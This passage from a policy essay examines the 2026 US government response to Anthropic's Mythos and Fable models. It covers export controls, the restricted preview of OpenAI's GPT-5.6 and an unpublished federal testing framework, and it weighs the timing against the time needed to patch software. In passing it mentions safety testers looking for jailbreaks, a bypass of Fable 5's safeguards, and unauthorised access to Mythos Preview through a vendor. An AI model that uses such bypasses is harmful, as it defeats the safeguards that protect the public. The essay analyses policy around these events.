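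According to Mayer Brown, the directive also departed from past practice in two other ways. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology, and in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive.

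The 2 June order did not prevent any of this. Its clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on voluntary sharing, so ten days later Commerce could impose a licence requirement under a different law.

A rule written beforehand would have helped most here. Anthropic says that the US government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. With an agreed standard and a deadline, officials would have had to decide what kind of failure justifies blocking a model and raise their objections before 9 June, while a delay would still have disrupted nobody's work. By Anthropic's account, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so Fable 5 would have passed a rule that blocked only models with a known one. If the rule had covered any bypass at all, it would have blocked Fable 5 and every other leading model. Neither standard is obviously right, but developers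 could have prepared for either. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, quotes the letter). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. The government had published no standard for lifting the controls,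 so other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid similar controls.

### A request to OpenAI

The administration dealt with OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The request was closer to what Sarma and colleagues recommend than the action against Anthropic was, because officials responded to what the model could do before it was released to the public.

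The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI complied on 26 June, saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. In practice, this was very close to the preclearance that the June order had stopped short of authorising.

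On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared the release after technical testing and talks with the company's executives. The limited preview therefore lasted 13 days. A rule written in advance might not have been faster, since the June order allows up to 30 days of government access before even trusted partners get a model. But with such a rule, OpenAI would have known how long the preview would last and what the model had to pass.

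### A framework that few people have seen

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Officials discussed it with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

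The limits on employees' access are an improvement because they address misuse inside the company. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which gives the government less warning than an early version would. Spreading the review across many offices also makes it unclear who must act on a bad result. Lawfare similarly questioned whether the White House's National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021 to coordinate such work, had really been leading the earlier response.

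Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Publishing them would, for example, show attackers what the government fears most. These reasons do not apply to the name of the decision-maker, the deadlines or the right of appeal, yet the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

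Allied governments also lost early access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In May companies had reportedly objected to a longer review partly because it could delay allies' access. Much of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview came from Britain's AISI, so delaying its tests also delays what everyone else can learn about new models.

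CAISI's position became less secure during the same months. In June the House science committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that by 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Test results from such a centre are less convincing than those from an independent body, especially to a company that suspects the government of favouring its rivals.

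On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, again by its own decision. Almost eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the public still did not know what result would lead the government to restrict a model.

### Was the response in time?

The first federal rule came 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first restriction came after 66 days, and the full reversal came after 84 days. These periods are short for a government but long compared with the time defenders had.

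A typical patch takes about 109 days, according to Mosk's data. The table shows, for each stage of the response, when such a patch would have been ready if work on it had started only then. The buffer is again the open-weight lag of four to seven months.

| Work on the patch starts with | Days after 7 April | Patch ready on day | In time for a buffer of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 0 | 109 | Four months or more |
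| The first reported draft order, 5 May | 28 | 137 | About four and a half months or more |
| The signed order, 2 June | 56 | 165 | About five and a half months or more |
| The clearinghouse deadline, 2 July | 86 | 195 | About six and a half months or more |
| The framework deadline, 1 August | 116 | 225 | More than seven months |

The Glasswing partners did not wait for the government. Mozilla, for example, fixed more security flaws in its Firefox browser in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The delay mattered for software makers outside the programme and organisations that depended on public help. If they waited for the clearinghouse, their patches would have been ready only after more than six months, and customers would still have had to install them. A rule that set up the clearinghouse as soon as a model passed a certain test could have saved most of the first 86 days.

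The June restriction also left defenders with less capable tools for 14 days. Nobody could use Mythos 5, including the organisations that Anthropic had chosen because they operate or protect important systems, though they could continue their work with older Anthropic models. The restriction did little to slow attackers, because Mythos 5 had never been on general sale and, by Anthropic's account, other public models could find the flaws that the bypass of Fable 5 revealed.

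### Unprepared, restrained or flexible?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who study AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think that the government was unprepared and swung from inaction to overreach. The dates support their view. The government imposed a worldwide licence requirement ten days after an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, then dropped the requirement 18 days later. In their view, hurried decisions rest on thin evidence and political chance, and these ones may have depended on a company's relations with the White House as much as on safety. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials restrict whatever comes to their attention and overlook whatever a developer hides. Because of what happened in June 2026, a company that finds a dangerous capability in its next model may decide not to tell officials.

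Bailey likewise says the administration was "caught flat-footed" because it had no reliable way to see new capabilities coming. Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino wrote the memo *After Mythos* while the White House was still weighing its options. To remedy the lack of warning, it proposed that intelligence officials work with CAISI to develop observable warning signs and tie them to responses defined in advance, such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defences. This is close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend for security policy, but firmer than their advice on trip wires. The memo does not set any thresholds either, so officials would still have had to set them, which is the hardest part of the work.

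Others think that restraint was right and that the danger was overstated. Leicht and Phillips-Robins name Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen as prominent sceptics who dismiss most such warnings as hypothetical. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic gains publicity by calling its own product dangerous, and that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws. Their argument is weak for Mythos Preview, because AISI independently confirmed its abilities and even Sacks conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". It is much stronger for the recall of Fable 5, where the government acted against a product with hundreds of millions of users and never showed the public why. But restraint also held up help for hospitals and utilities, because the order that the White House delayed in May included that help as well as the review of new models. The reported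 objections were mainly to the review.

A third view is that improvisation worked. Officials had no experience with models of this kind, and a detailed law written in 2025 might have prescribed the wrong response. Instead, companies limited access, defenders repaired thousands of flaws, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after a 13-day preview. The government also dropped its worst measure within three weeks, and it could hardly have repealed a statute that quickly.

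This view explains the outcome fairly well, but most of the credit belongs to Anthropic's decision in April. To force a less careful developer to withhold such a model, the government would have had to stretch export law, as it did in June. Limited access was also imperfect, since at least one group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. The same flexibility allowed both the mistake and its quick reversal. A short law could have specified who decides, on what evidence and for how long, while keeping much of that flexibility and letting experts update the tests.

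### Why the same approach would be harder next time

Every restriction in this episode depended on a company being able to switch off its model. A letter from the Commerce Department could stop an American developer from offering further downloads of an open-weight model, but it could not disable existing copies. It would have even less effect on a foreign developer such as Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 the same month the White House presented its framework to companies.

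The framework does not solve this problem. It excludes open models from its tests and, according to Axios, includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict them after release. There is a case for not restricting models that nobody can recall, but that does not justify leaving them untested. With testing, hospitals and software makers would at least know how much time they had left to prepare.

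Leicht and Phillips-Robins also point out that officials approve a closed model partly because of its safeguards. If officials judged an open model by what it can do without safeguards, they might never approve a capable one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI to develop tests and standards for open models now, so that a ban does not become the default.

Biological risks would be even harder to handle, because defences such as stockpiles and DNA-screening laws can take years to put in place, however early defenders get access to a model. A quicker decision could have made a real difference in the cyber case, where the 56 days before the first order were about half the time needed for a typical patch, but saving 56 days would hardly matter for a measure that takes years.

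The June order might not identify such a model. It calls for tests of cyber capabilities only, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader, but the term isn't clearly defined, so developers can't tell whether they have to ask.
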